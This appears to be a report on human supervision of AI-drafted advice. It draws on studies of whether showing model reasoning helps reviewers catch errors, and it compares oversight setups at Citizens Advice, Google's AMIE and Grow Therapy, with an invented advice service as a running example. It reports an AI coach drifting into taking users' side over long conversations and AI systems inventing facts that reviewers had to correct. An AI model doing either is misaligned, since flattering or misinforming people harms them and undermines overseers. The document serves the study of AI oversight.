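### How accuracy can rise while more errors get through

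Suppose the invented service tries two versions of its review screen on 1,000 drafts each. One version shows supervisors the client's file and the draft, and the other adds the trace. With the trace, supervisors approve 95% of the correct drafts instead of 90%. But their catch rate, the share of wrong drafts they reject or correct, falls from 70% to 60%.

| Outcome for 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong (invented) | Without the trace | With the trace |
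|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts approved | 810 | 855 |
| Correct drafts rejected or needlessly changed | 90 | 45 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong drafts released | 30 | 40 |
| Drafts handled correctly | 880 (88%) | 915 (91.5%) |

A manager who looked only at the accuracy in the bottom row would add the trace to every screen, and ten more clients a week would get wrong advice. Accuracy rises because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. A five-point gain on the correct drafts adds 45 good decisions, while a ten-point loss on the wrong drafts removes only ten. At these rates, the trace improves accuracy whenever fewer than a third of the drafts are wrong. Even approving every draft unread would be 90% accurate, which is better than careful review without the trace.

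The manager has to compare the harm from the two kinds of mistake. With the trace, reviewers make 45 fewer needless interventions but release ten more errors, so showing it is worthwhile only if a released error does less harm than 4.5 needless interventions. A needless intervention might take ten minutes and delay a reply until the next morning, whereas a client might lose her benefit because of a released error. This service should therefore leave the trace off the screen.

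The trace could have made supervisors better at telling right drafts from wrong ones, or merely readier to approve both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong drafts rejected) − *z*(share of correct drafts rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A supervisor who rejects right and wrong drafts equally often has a *d′* of zero. In the example, *d′* is 1.81 without the trace and 1.90 with it, so the supervisors' judgement has hardly improved. Most of the change comes from supervisors approving drafts more readily, which is what automation bias would produce.

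An experiment on visible reasoning is much more useful to an advice service if it reports separately how people responded to right and wrong advice.

### The experiment with radiologists

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and asked each to diagnose the same 20 patients. Each case came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses and could take as long as they wanted.

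The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three saw different kinds of GPT-4 output, with its mistakes left in. The last column of the table gives the share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that the radiologists adopted. Where it shows two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second is for those with an incorrect explanation.

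| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Wrong diagnoses adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (not significant) | 63.3%, 80.0% |
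| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The 12.2-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The group shown step-by-step reasoning also beat the group shown only a diagnosis by 7.2 points, though the interval for that difference, 0.3 to 14.2 points, barely excludes zero.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it. That fits the comparison with the list of five diagnoses, whose readers adopted wrong advice more than twice as often. But radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the bare diagnosis with almost no reasoning, which doesn't fit. They did adopt correct diagnoses more often, 90.8% to 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% to 90.1% for the bare diagnosis. Like the supervisors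 in the invented trial, they accepted more of the good advice, but they didn't accept noticeably more of the bad.

The reasoning in this experiment was also very different from a raw trace. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, and the explanations averaged 189 words. They were closer to written rationales, and they provide little evidence about how a radiologist would cope with 15,000 words of unedited reasoning.

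Asking for the steps also changed GPT-4's answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, if everyone in the group followed it and no one would have reached it alone. Some of the 7.2-point advantage may therefore come from better advice, and the displayed reasoning may have added little.

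Spitzer and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the group shown step-by-step reasoning still did better. Second, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy there was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the list of five, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also uses less data, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

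The advantage over a diagnosis alone was also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists do better with GPT-4 and its reasoning than with no AI, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning itself caused the improvement.

GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups. Radiologists who copied every diagnosis that came with step-by-step reasoning would have scored 80%, so deferring more would have made them more accurate, as it would in the invented service. The experiment also covered only one session in one specialty and didn't measure how much the wrong diagnoses would have harmed patients.

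### When a rationale makes people defer

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, found a similar rise in deference and no benefit from the explanations. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions about which entries should go through to the next round. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

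Evaluators with AI support were 19% more likely to make the decision that GPT-4 recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They made better decisions than evaluators working alone, whether they saw only the recommendation or also its rationale. Seeing the rationale made them more likely to follow the recommendation but did not further improve their decisions.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the paper that compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more entries that the panel would have put through. The paper attributes this to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, since the panel's view isn't a fact in the way that a diagnosis is. But the evaluators' only reason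 to prefer GPT-4's view to the panel's was that it came with an argument.

Other experiments have directly compared how people respond to right and wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people reasoning traces and explanations the model wrote after its answer. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations, however persuasive, made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a simple prediction. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

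DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI. When the AI was right, written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. The explanations often made them more confident in the wrong answer, even though the researchers had deliberately made some explanations poor.

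The physicians were harder to mislead. AI support improved their accuracy by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could help a supervisor even without a gain in accuracy, because she could refer the cases she felt unsure about to a colleague.

DHInsights reports that the physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. This resistance does not protect a physician who has already made the same mistake as the AI. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would lead her to read the explanation as further support. The problem is worse in the appeal case. The adviser thought the client was out of time, and a trace that counts the days to 3 April would seem to confirm it. But her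 own remark had helped to produce that trace, so if she reviewed the draft herself, she would be treating her own opinion as independent evidence.

Machine reviewers have similar weaknesses. In a 2026 test, one missed more violations when it read the full trace as well as the actions. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a language model judging another model's predictions became worse at flagging unreliable ones when it also read a written explanation. Its stated confidence rose even when the researchers replaced the explanation with placebo text, so the explanation's content had little to do with the increase. These results concern software and may not carry over to people, but a service can't assume that a machine reviewer would be less swayed by a persuasive trace than its supervisors are.

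### What people misread in a trace

People may also misunderstand how the steps in a trace depend on one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence from a trace, kept everything else the same, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

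They then gave 80 graduates 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they marked a sentence in a trace and four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four would change the later sentence if it were missing. As a hint, the graduates also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote something different in its place only when the researchers removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, as the one that mattered. The model probably didn't need that sentence because it could still find the distance in the question.

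Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, when guessing would have given 25%. The best scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better, and neither did those who took longer over a question. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

Participants' scores depended more on which model wrote the reasoning than on who read it. They scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9%, worse than guessing, on traces from Qwen3-32B. Their ordinary reading habits seem to have led them to the wrong sentence in the Qwen traces.

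Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate traces rather than take them at face value. Their test is demanding, because changing a sentence doesn't necessarily change the answer. In the James example, the model just began its working differently. The test also didn't require anyone to find a mistake. A supervisor can notice that a trace gives the wrong date for a letter without knowing which later steps relied on that date.

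The results are more worrying for the manager who wants to know why the system went wrong. In the appeal case she would probably blame the step "late appeals may exist, unsure", since the right rule seems to come up there and then go unused. She has no good reason to trust this natural reading until she has deleted or changed that step and run the model again.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different comparisons. Spitzer and colleagues' headline figure compares radiologists who had GPT-4's reasoning with radiologists who had no AI. Lane and colleagues also found that people did better with AI and a rationale than without AI. Their discouraging result came from comparing a recommendation that included a rationale with a recommendation alone. That second comparison is the relevant one for a service that already uses AI to draft its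 advice, and the evidence from it for showing the reasoning is mixed at best.

How reviewers respond to reasoning depends on the task, because some claims are much easier to check than others. If GPT-4 writes that a scan shows a mass in the left lung, a radiologist can look at the scan, but an evaluator has no equivalent way to check whether a health project is original. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the competition experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues divided GPT-4's reasons for rejection into objective and subjective ones. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when the reasons were objective, but when they were subjective, it made evaluators follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often.

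The same paper measured how closely evaluators engaged with the AI's advice by tracking their mouse movements and clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to examine. Close reading may have helped them find faults, or they may have disagreed from the start and clicked around for reasons to justify their view.

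People may not check a claim, even when they could, if checking takes too long. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports researcher Vasconcelos's view that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. In one experiment she describes, people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading the passage or studying the AI's explanation. Both were equally hard, so she wasn't surprised that people just accepted the AI's answer.

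In the invented service, a supervisor can check "your month ended on 3 April" against the date on the letter in a few seconds. She has far more to check in a 2,000-word trace that recommends insolvency over a repayment plan, and much of it concerns judgements about what the client can accept. Managers most want to see the reasoning for this kind of advice, but the competition experiment suggests that this is also where a rationale is most likely to persuade people without improving their decisions.

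Readers also differ in what they know. In the skin study, physicians could compare the explanation with their own reading of the photograph, while many laypeople had only the explanation. Yet in the competition experiment, rationales affected experts and non-experts alike. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for the competition's organiser, sponsored it or reviewed for it. These people know the screening process well, but that doesn't give them a right answer to compare with GPT-4's. Expertise probably protects a reader only when she can work out the answer independently. A benefits specialist who reviews debt advice may not be able to do that, which would put her closer to the laypeople.

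The client is also a lay reader, so the skin study suggests that she may become more confident in a wrong answer and less likely to question it if the service sends her the model's reasoning along with its advice.

Reviewers who find the reasoning complete may also stop using knowledge that only they have. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states this finding in its title. For example, an adviser may remember from a phone call that the client sounded confused about the letter, which could support a late appeal. If the AI's reasoning covers the dates thoroughly, the adviser may not think to add this.

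The format of the reasoning also matters, but people's opinions of a format are a poor guide to how well it works. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 with summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and reasoning that the researchers verified as correct. Participants found the raw traces hardest to interpret and reported the most mental effort and frustration with them. This is a good reason not to give busy supervisors raw traces. But supervisors won't necessarily catch more errors with a summary, which can be easier to read because it leaves out the doubts.

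Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with AI explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text the most, found decision trees the least tiring and took longest with flowcharts. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, but they were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, which left very little room for any format to improve it.

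Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that radiologists rated the three kinds of AI output as about equally helpful, although they were more accurate with some than with others. A service that asks its supervisors which screen they prefer will therefore learn which is pleasant to use, but little about which leads them to miss errors.

The content of the explanation may matter more than its layout. In the radiology experiment, people who saw five possible diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong one. The researchers suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so the reader stops looking for others. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, arguments for and against the AI's answer were the only explanations that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both formats give the reader more than one possibility, but a list of diagnoses gives a reason to believe each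 of them, while an argument against the answer gives the reader something specific to look for.

### A better screen for the appeal draft

For the invented service, these results support showing the supervisor the structured rationale alongside the client's file and the draft, and keeping the raw trace one click away for when she already has a doubt to follow up. Whether she should form her own view before seeing the draft is a question about how to organise her work.

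The service could also ask a model, in a separate request, to write the strongest case against the draft, and show it on the screen. For the appeal draft, it might read: "The client was in hospital for most of March. Check whether the tribunal accepts late appeals." The model only has to notice a fact in the file that the draft ignores. It doesn't need to know the rule, which its search had missed, because the supervisor can look it up.

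The objections will sometimes be wrong, which may lead supervisors to reject more correct drafts. If a model produces a weak objection to every draft, supervisors will also learn to skip the objections. The evidence that arguments on both sides help comes from one experiment outside advice work, so the service should try showing both sides on some drafts before adopting the practice.

It should also ask supervisors to mark where a faulty draft went wrong. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who judged a response incorrect gave feedback on the step that contained the error. Without that information, a supervisor who rejects the appeal draft because she dislikes its tone counts as having caught the mistake about late appeals.

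The trial has to run long enough to detect a fall in the catch rate. Suppose the service randomly assigns half of its drafts to each screen, and specialists later establish which drafts were wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals of correct drafts from 90% to 95%, the trial needs about 430 correct drafts per screen, which takes just under a week. For the same chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%, it needs about 350 wrong drafts per screen. At 100 wrong drafts a week, that takes seven weeks, unless the service adds seeded errors. A manager who stops the trial after the first week will probably see that showing the trace increases approvals of correct drafts, but miss that it lowers the catch rate.

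## Organising the supervisor's work

A well-designed screen helps only if the supervisor has time to read it and the power to act on it. A service has to decide who reviews the AI's advice, when, and how much of it.

Four real arrangements show the options. Caddy is an assistant that answers advisers' questions at Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities in England and Wales. Researchers have tested one version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, with actors playing patients (g-AMIE) and another with real patients at a clinic in Boston. Grow Therapy, an American company, runs an AI coach for people to use between therapy sessions.

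| System | Who supervises | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy | Experienced advice staff | Draft answer with links to its sources | Approve or reject the answer and add comments |
| g-AMIE | A primary care physician | Transcript, structured note and draft message to the patient | Edit the note and message, then send the message or ask for another consultation |
| AMIE at the clinic | A physician who watches the chat live | The patient's chat window | Stop the chat, or correct it in a talk with the patient afterwards |
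| Grow Therapy | Software, the client's therapist and a team of clinicians | Alerts, whole conversations and automatic quality scores | Pause or switch off the coach for a client, or change how it works |

With Caddy and g-AMIE, a supervisor must approve the advice before it is sent. At the clinic and at Grow Therapy, the AI's messages reach people immediately, and supervisors can only interrupt or correct problems afterwards.

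### Advice that waits for approval

Citizens Advice introduced Caddy because trainee advisers had more questions than their supervisors could answer promptly. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process. An adviser types a question about a client's problem. Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. According to the user guide *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees only the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in her own words.

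The supervisor's approval also makes clear who is responsible for the advice. In the UK, organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice says Caddy fits these rules because it doesn't advise anyone directly, and a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every answer.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) helped to develop Caddy. DSIT's *Caddy* gives initial results from a randomised trial, in which 80% of the answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. Generating, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. This comparison doesn't show how much the supervisor's check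 contributed.

The 80% is an approval rate, though Stanford Justice Innovation presents it as accuracy. A supervisor who approved every draft unread would produce a rate of 100%. If Caddy's supervisors caught 60% of the wrong drafts and rejected 5% of the correct ones, an 80% approval rate would mean that about 273 of every 1,000 drafts were wrong and that supervisors approved about 109 of those. The figure could also understate Caddy's accuracy, because supervisors may have revised correct answers to make them clearer. To measure accuracy, specialists would have to work out the right answers independently.

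Supervisors are still a bottleneck. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and that Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced staff. Citizens Advice also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review. This would save supervisors from checking the same answer repeatedly, but an answer that is accurate in general can be wrong for a particular client. For example, "You have one month to appeal" could pass every check and still mislead a client who spent that month in hospital.

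An adviser who uses Caddy has to wait for the supervisor while her client waits. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that avoids this by separating the conversation from the advice. Its chatbot asks about the patient's symptoms but may not suggest a diagnosis or treatment, and another part of the system checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. The system then drafts a message to the patient and writes a structured note, which covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. A physician can review the note and the message hours later, when she has time.

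The researchers tested this on 60 simulated cases. The 20 reviewing physicians each had more than five years' experience and had supervised other clinicians. They also reviewed the same cases handled by less experienced physicians and by nurse practitioners or physician assistants, without knowing who or what had conducted each interview. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The physicians sent g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

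The reviewers' edits did not reliably improve the advice. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and found them better in only four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. They also thought that the reviewer had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Yet the reviewers consistently corrected statements that g-AMIE had made up. A reviewer can check such a statement against the transcript, but choosing between plausible diagnoses takes judgement, and the physicians often disagreed with one another about those choices.

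Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, suggest several reasons for the poor results. The reviewers had no special training in this work and did not know what kind of clinic they were supposed to be working in. Some of their edits served purposes, such as billing, that the independent physicians may not have shared. g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so a change was more likely to make them worse. Any of these could be true, but the result still suggests that a supervisor's changes need checking too.

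### Advice that goes out unless someone steps in

At the Boston clinic, AMIE talked directly to patients and told them what might be wrong. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients chat with it in the five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat from start to finish by video call while the patient shared a screen. She had to interrupt if she saw any of the following:

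1. an immediate concern that the patient might harm herself or someone else
2. significant emotional distress over the interaction with the AI
3. a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
4. a request from the patient to end the session

The supervisors did not stop any of the chats, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient about her case. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as still to come. Counting only the stops would miss this error.

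The stop criteria were also not designed to test whether AMIE's diagnoses were right. AMIE's first choice matched the eventual diagnosis in 55 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its full list included that diagnosis in 88. AMIE presented the list as possibilities to discuss with a doctor, so the supervisors had no reason to stop a chat just because the first choice was wrong. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and patients with mental health complaints. Its 100 chats are also too few to rule out rare failures.

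Treating clinicians were meant to provide a further check, since they received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. But they returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 patients, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to read either document.

Live supervision also takes a lot of the supervisor's time. A physician had to attend every chat and the discussion that followed, and often had to help the patient log in and share a screen. Brodeur and colleagues describe the arrangement as resource-intensive but a possible gold standard for safety. If each of the invented service's 1,000 clients had one 20-minute chat a week, watching every chat would take about 333 hours a week.

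Grow Therapy has far too many conversations for that. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 of them over about ten months with three layers of protection.

The first layer is the coach's design. Psychologists wrote its instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The company also tests it on simulated clients, such as one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of his medication.

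The second layer works during the conversation, when a separate language model checks each message from the client for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows the client how to reach a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. For less serious concerns, the coach asks the client whether she is safe and suggests where to find support.

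The third layer is for finding faults in the system as a whole. Another model scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers review a selection. They prioritise safety alerts and look more often at unusually long or low-scoring conversations. They also review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

This review found that the coach often took the client's side in disputes with others. The longer the conversation, the more the coach adopted the client's view, because it could draw on so much of what she had written. After the company reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could use, the coach's scores improved. A supervisor who approved replies one at a time might have missed this problem, since each sympathetic reply could look reasonable on its own.

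By the time a service finds a fault this way, it has already exposed people to it. That may be acceptable for a coach that leaves diagnosis and treatment to a therapist, but less so for the appeal draft, because the client could drop her case weeks before anyone notices that the system keeps overlooking late appeals.

Scult and colleagues report that reviewers confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. This shows that the flags help reviewers find poor conversations, but not how many poor conversations go unflagged. Suppose the software flags 50 conversations in 1,000, and that 20% of those are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. Ten poor conversations would be flagged and about 48 would not. If the software flagged 200 conversations at the same rates, it would catch 40 of the 80 poor ones. The paper gives the ratio but not the number of conversations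 flagged, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

### Whether any of the supervisors read the model's reasoning

No published account of the four systems describes a supervisor reading a raw reasoning trace. Caddy's supervisors get a draft and links to its sources. The physicians who supervised AMIE at the clinic saw what the patient saw, and Grow Therapy's clinicians read conversations and scores.

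Brodeur and colleagues withheld AMIE's traces from the clinicians who treated the patients, mainly because nobody would have had time to read them before an appointment. If every trace in the invented service were 15,000 words long, supervisors reading 250 words a minute would need 1,000 hours a week to read them all.

The researchers did analyse the traces, and found that AMIE grew more confident over the course of a conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right, and that its confidence did not predict its accuracy. They conclude that showing traces to physicians is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't show the traces to any physicians, and experiments that did show people a model's reasoning have had mixed results.

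g-AMIE's reviewers came closest to seeing the model's reasoning, because the structured note included a written rationale for the diagnoses. They often deleted it to make the note shorter. They may have read it first and found it useful, but they evidently didn't think that the next reader needed it.

The supervisors in these systems relied on their own expertise, along with source documents or a record of the conversation. The systems therefore provide evidence about human supervision, but almost none about whether visible reasoning improves it.

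### The cost of reviewing every draft

If a supervisor in the invented service spends four minutes on each draft, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs spent only on reviewing. Reviewing 40 drafts in an afternoon would take two hours and 40 minutes without a break.

Four minutes may be too little for a difficult case. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested an AI that drafts letters confirming the advice a client has received. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that over 45% of more than 500 letters were ready to send and a further 47% needed less than two to three minutes of editing. But those letters only have to reflect an earlier conversation, whereas to check the appeal draft, a supervisor has to read the client's message, notice the hospital stay and look up the rule on late appeals.

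Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every output doesn't work on a large scale and may even reduce safety. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As an AI becomes more accurate, its reviewer spends less time exercising clinical judgement and more time waiting for rare errors. Reviewing each reply would also make the coach much less useful to someone who wants to talk at midnight.

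The supervisor's own experience of rejecting drafts makes the problem worse. Let *w* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *r* the share of correct drafts that she rejects. Then the share of her rejections that are justified is:

*wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*r*)

The table assumes that the supervisor catches 60% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of correct ones. It compares the invented service's usual week with one in which a better model gets only ten drafts wrong.

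| Result for 1,000 drafts (invented) | 100 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 60 | 6 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 57% | 11% |
| Wrong drafts released | 40 | 4 |
| Hours of review for each error caught | 1.1 | 11 |

Clients are much better off with the better model, since four wrong replies reach them instead of 40. The supervisor does her job as well as before, but now eight or nine of every ten drafts she rejects are fine. At these rates, most of her rejections are mistaken whenever fewer than about 77 drafts in 1,000 are wrong.

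She will also hear sooner about correct drafts she rejects than about wrong ones she approves. The adviser may complain within the hour, while the client may not find out for months and may never connect the lost benefit with the advice. Rejecting drafts will come to seem pointless, and she may start to approve anything that looks reasonable. If her catch rate falls to 30%, she will let through seven of the ten wrong drafts. The service's records will meanwhile look better, because she is approving more drafts and clearing them faster.

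Even an inattentive supervisor catches some errors, and if she finds only 30 of 100 wrong drafts, she has protected 30 clients. Reviewing everything makes advice less safe only if it takes time away from checks that would catch more errors, or if other people become careless because they assume she will catch everything. An adviser who sees that a supervisor has approved an answer may well stop questioning it. Scult and colleagues did not test either possibility or compare their arrangement with full review. Three of the five work for Grow Therapy, another advises it, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research.

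Full review makes most sense when a service is new, because nobody yet knows where the errors are. Pearson calls the supervisor's check a crucial safeguard where accuracy is paramount, although he expects Citizens Advice to automate consistently correct answers later. Caddy's supervisors withheld or revised about one draft in five, so faults were too common for vigilance research to apply. An advice service can also usually wait an hour for approval, unlike someone talking to a coach at midnight. The invented service, with 100 wrong drafts a week, should review every draft for now. If the number of wrong drafts falls to ten a week, it will have good reason to review fewer drafts more carefully.

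### Choosing which drafts to review

The service could choose which drafts to review by how likely they are to be wrong. When the manager sorted the weekly drafts by difficulty for the model, the 600 easy ones contained 18 errors and the other 400 contained 82. If supervisors reviewed only those 400, they could spend ten minutes on each in the same 67 hours, but all 18 errors in the easy group would reach clients. Supervisors would have to catch more than 73% of the 82 errors to do better than the 60 they catch now. They might manage that with the extra time, but the service would need to test it.

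The consequences of a wrong draft also matter. A client who gets the wrong opening hours can ring again, but one who is wrongly told she has no right of appeal may give up. The service could therefore require review of every draft that tells a client she can't do something, or that mentions a deadline, a court or the loss of a home. Under this rule, the appeal draft would go to a supervisor even if the model usually answered such questions correctly.

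It should keep reviewing a random sample of the remaining drafts, as Grow Therapy does with unflagged conversations. Otherwise it could not tell when a rule change had made an easy question hard.

### Judging the case before reading the draft

A supervisor who reads the draft first may find it hard to think of a different answer. The physicians who watched AMIE at the clinic warned of this "anchoring", in which the first diagnosis someone sees influences their own too much. These physicians had some protection because they followed the patient's account as it developed and could form a view before AMIE listed its diagnoses. g-AMIE's reviewers, however, opened a screen that already contained the assessment, the plan and the message to the patient.

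In the invented service, the screen could show the supervisor only the client's message and letter until she has written a line about what the reply should cover. For the appeal case, she might write, "Out of time, but in hospital. Late appeal?" She would then notice at once that the draft doesn't mention late appeals. The screen should also hide the adviser's remark until then, since the remark could mislead her as it misled the model.

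None of the four studies compared reviewers who judged first with reviewers who saw the draft first, so the benefit of judging first is uncertain. If writing the line adds two minutes per draft, it would take another 33 hours a week for all 1,000 drafts, or just over three hours for the 100 with the most serious consequences. The service could start with those 100 and see whether the catch rate rises.

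### The power to refuse and somewhere to send hard cases

A supervisor with the authority to reject a draft can still find it difficult to do so. Approving an answer in Caddy takes one click, but if she rejects it, the adviser still needs an answer, and the supervisor may have to write it. When she is busy, that gives her a reason to approve a draft she has doubts about. A service can reduce this pressure by letting her send the draft to a colleague who has time set aside for rewriting, and by not judging her on how many drafts she clears.

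She also needs the power to stop more than one draft at a time. If the search tool keeps missing the section on late appeals and she can only reject drafts one by one, she will catch only the errors she happens to notice. At Grow Therapy, a therapist can switch off the coach for one client or for all of her clients. A supervisor in the invented service should likewise be able to stop the AI from drafting replies about appeals until someone has fixed the search.

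Supervisors sometimes need options besides approving or rejecting the AI's advice. In interviews after the g-AMIE study, reviewing physicians said they wanted more than the two options on their screen, such as calling the patient themselves, ordering tests or arranging emergency care. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the physicians might have made different decisions with such options, so how often they sent g-AMIE's messages may partly reflect the lack of alternatives.

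Some drafts will also fall outside a supervisor's own field. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. Questions it can't answer go to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer. This relies on the software to detect that it can't answer, which the model in the appeal case failed to do, so a service should let the supervisor refer cases as well.

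Every referral needs a named recipient and a time limit, or urgent cases will sit in a queue. If the supervisor suspects the client can still appeal but isn't sure of the rule, she could send a short reply the same day: "You may still be able to appeal. Please don't drop your case; a specialist will call you tomorrow."

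## Checking that review works and stating what it shows

Counts of approvals, overrides and subsequent incidents can all look good when supervisors approve every draft. A manager checking whether review works will probably start with these numbers, since she already has them.

### Why the obvious numbers mislead

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), reviewers with more cases than they can handle keep approving at the usual pace, so the institution appears to function as before.

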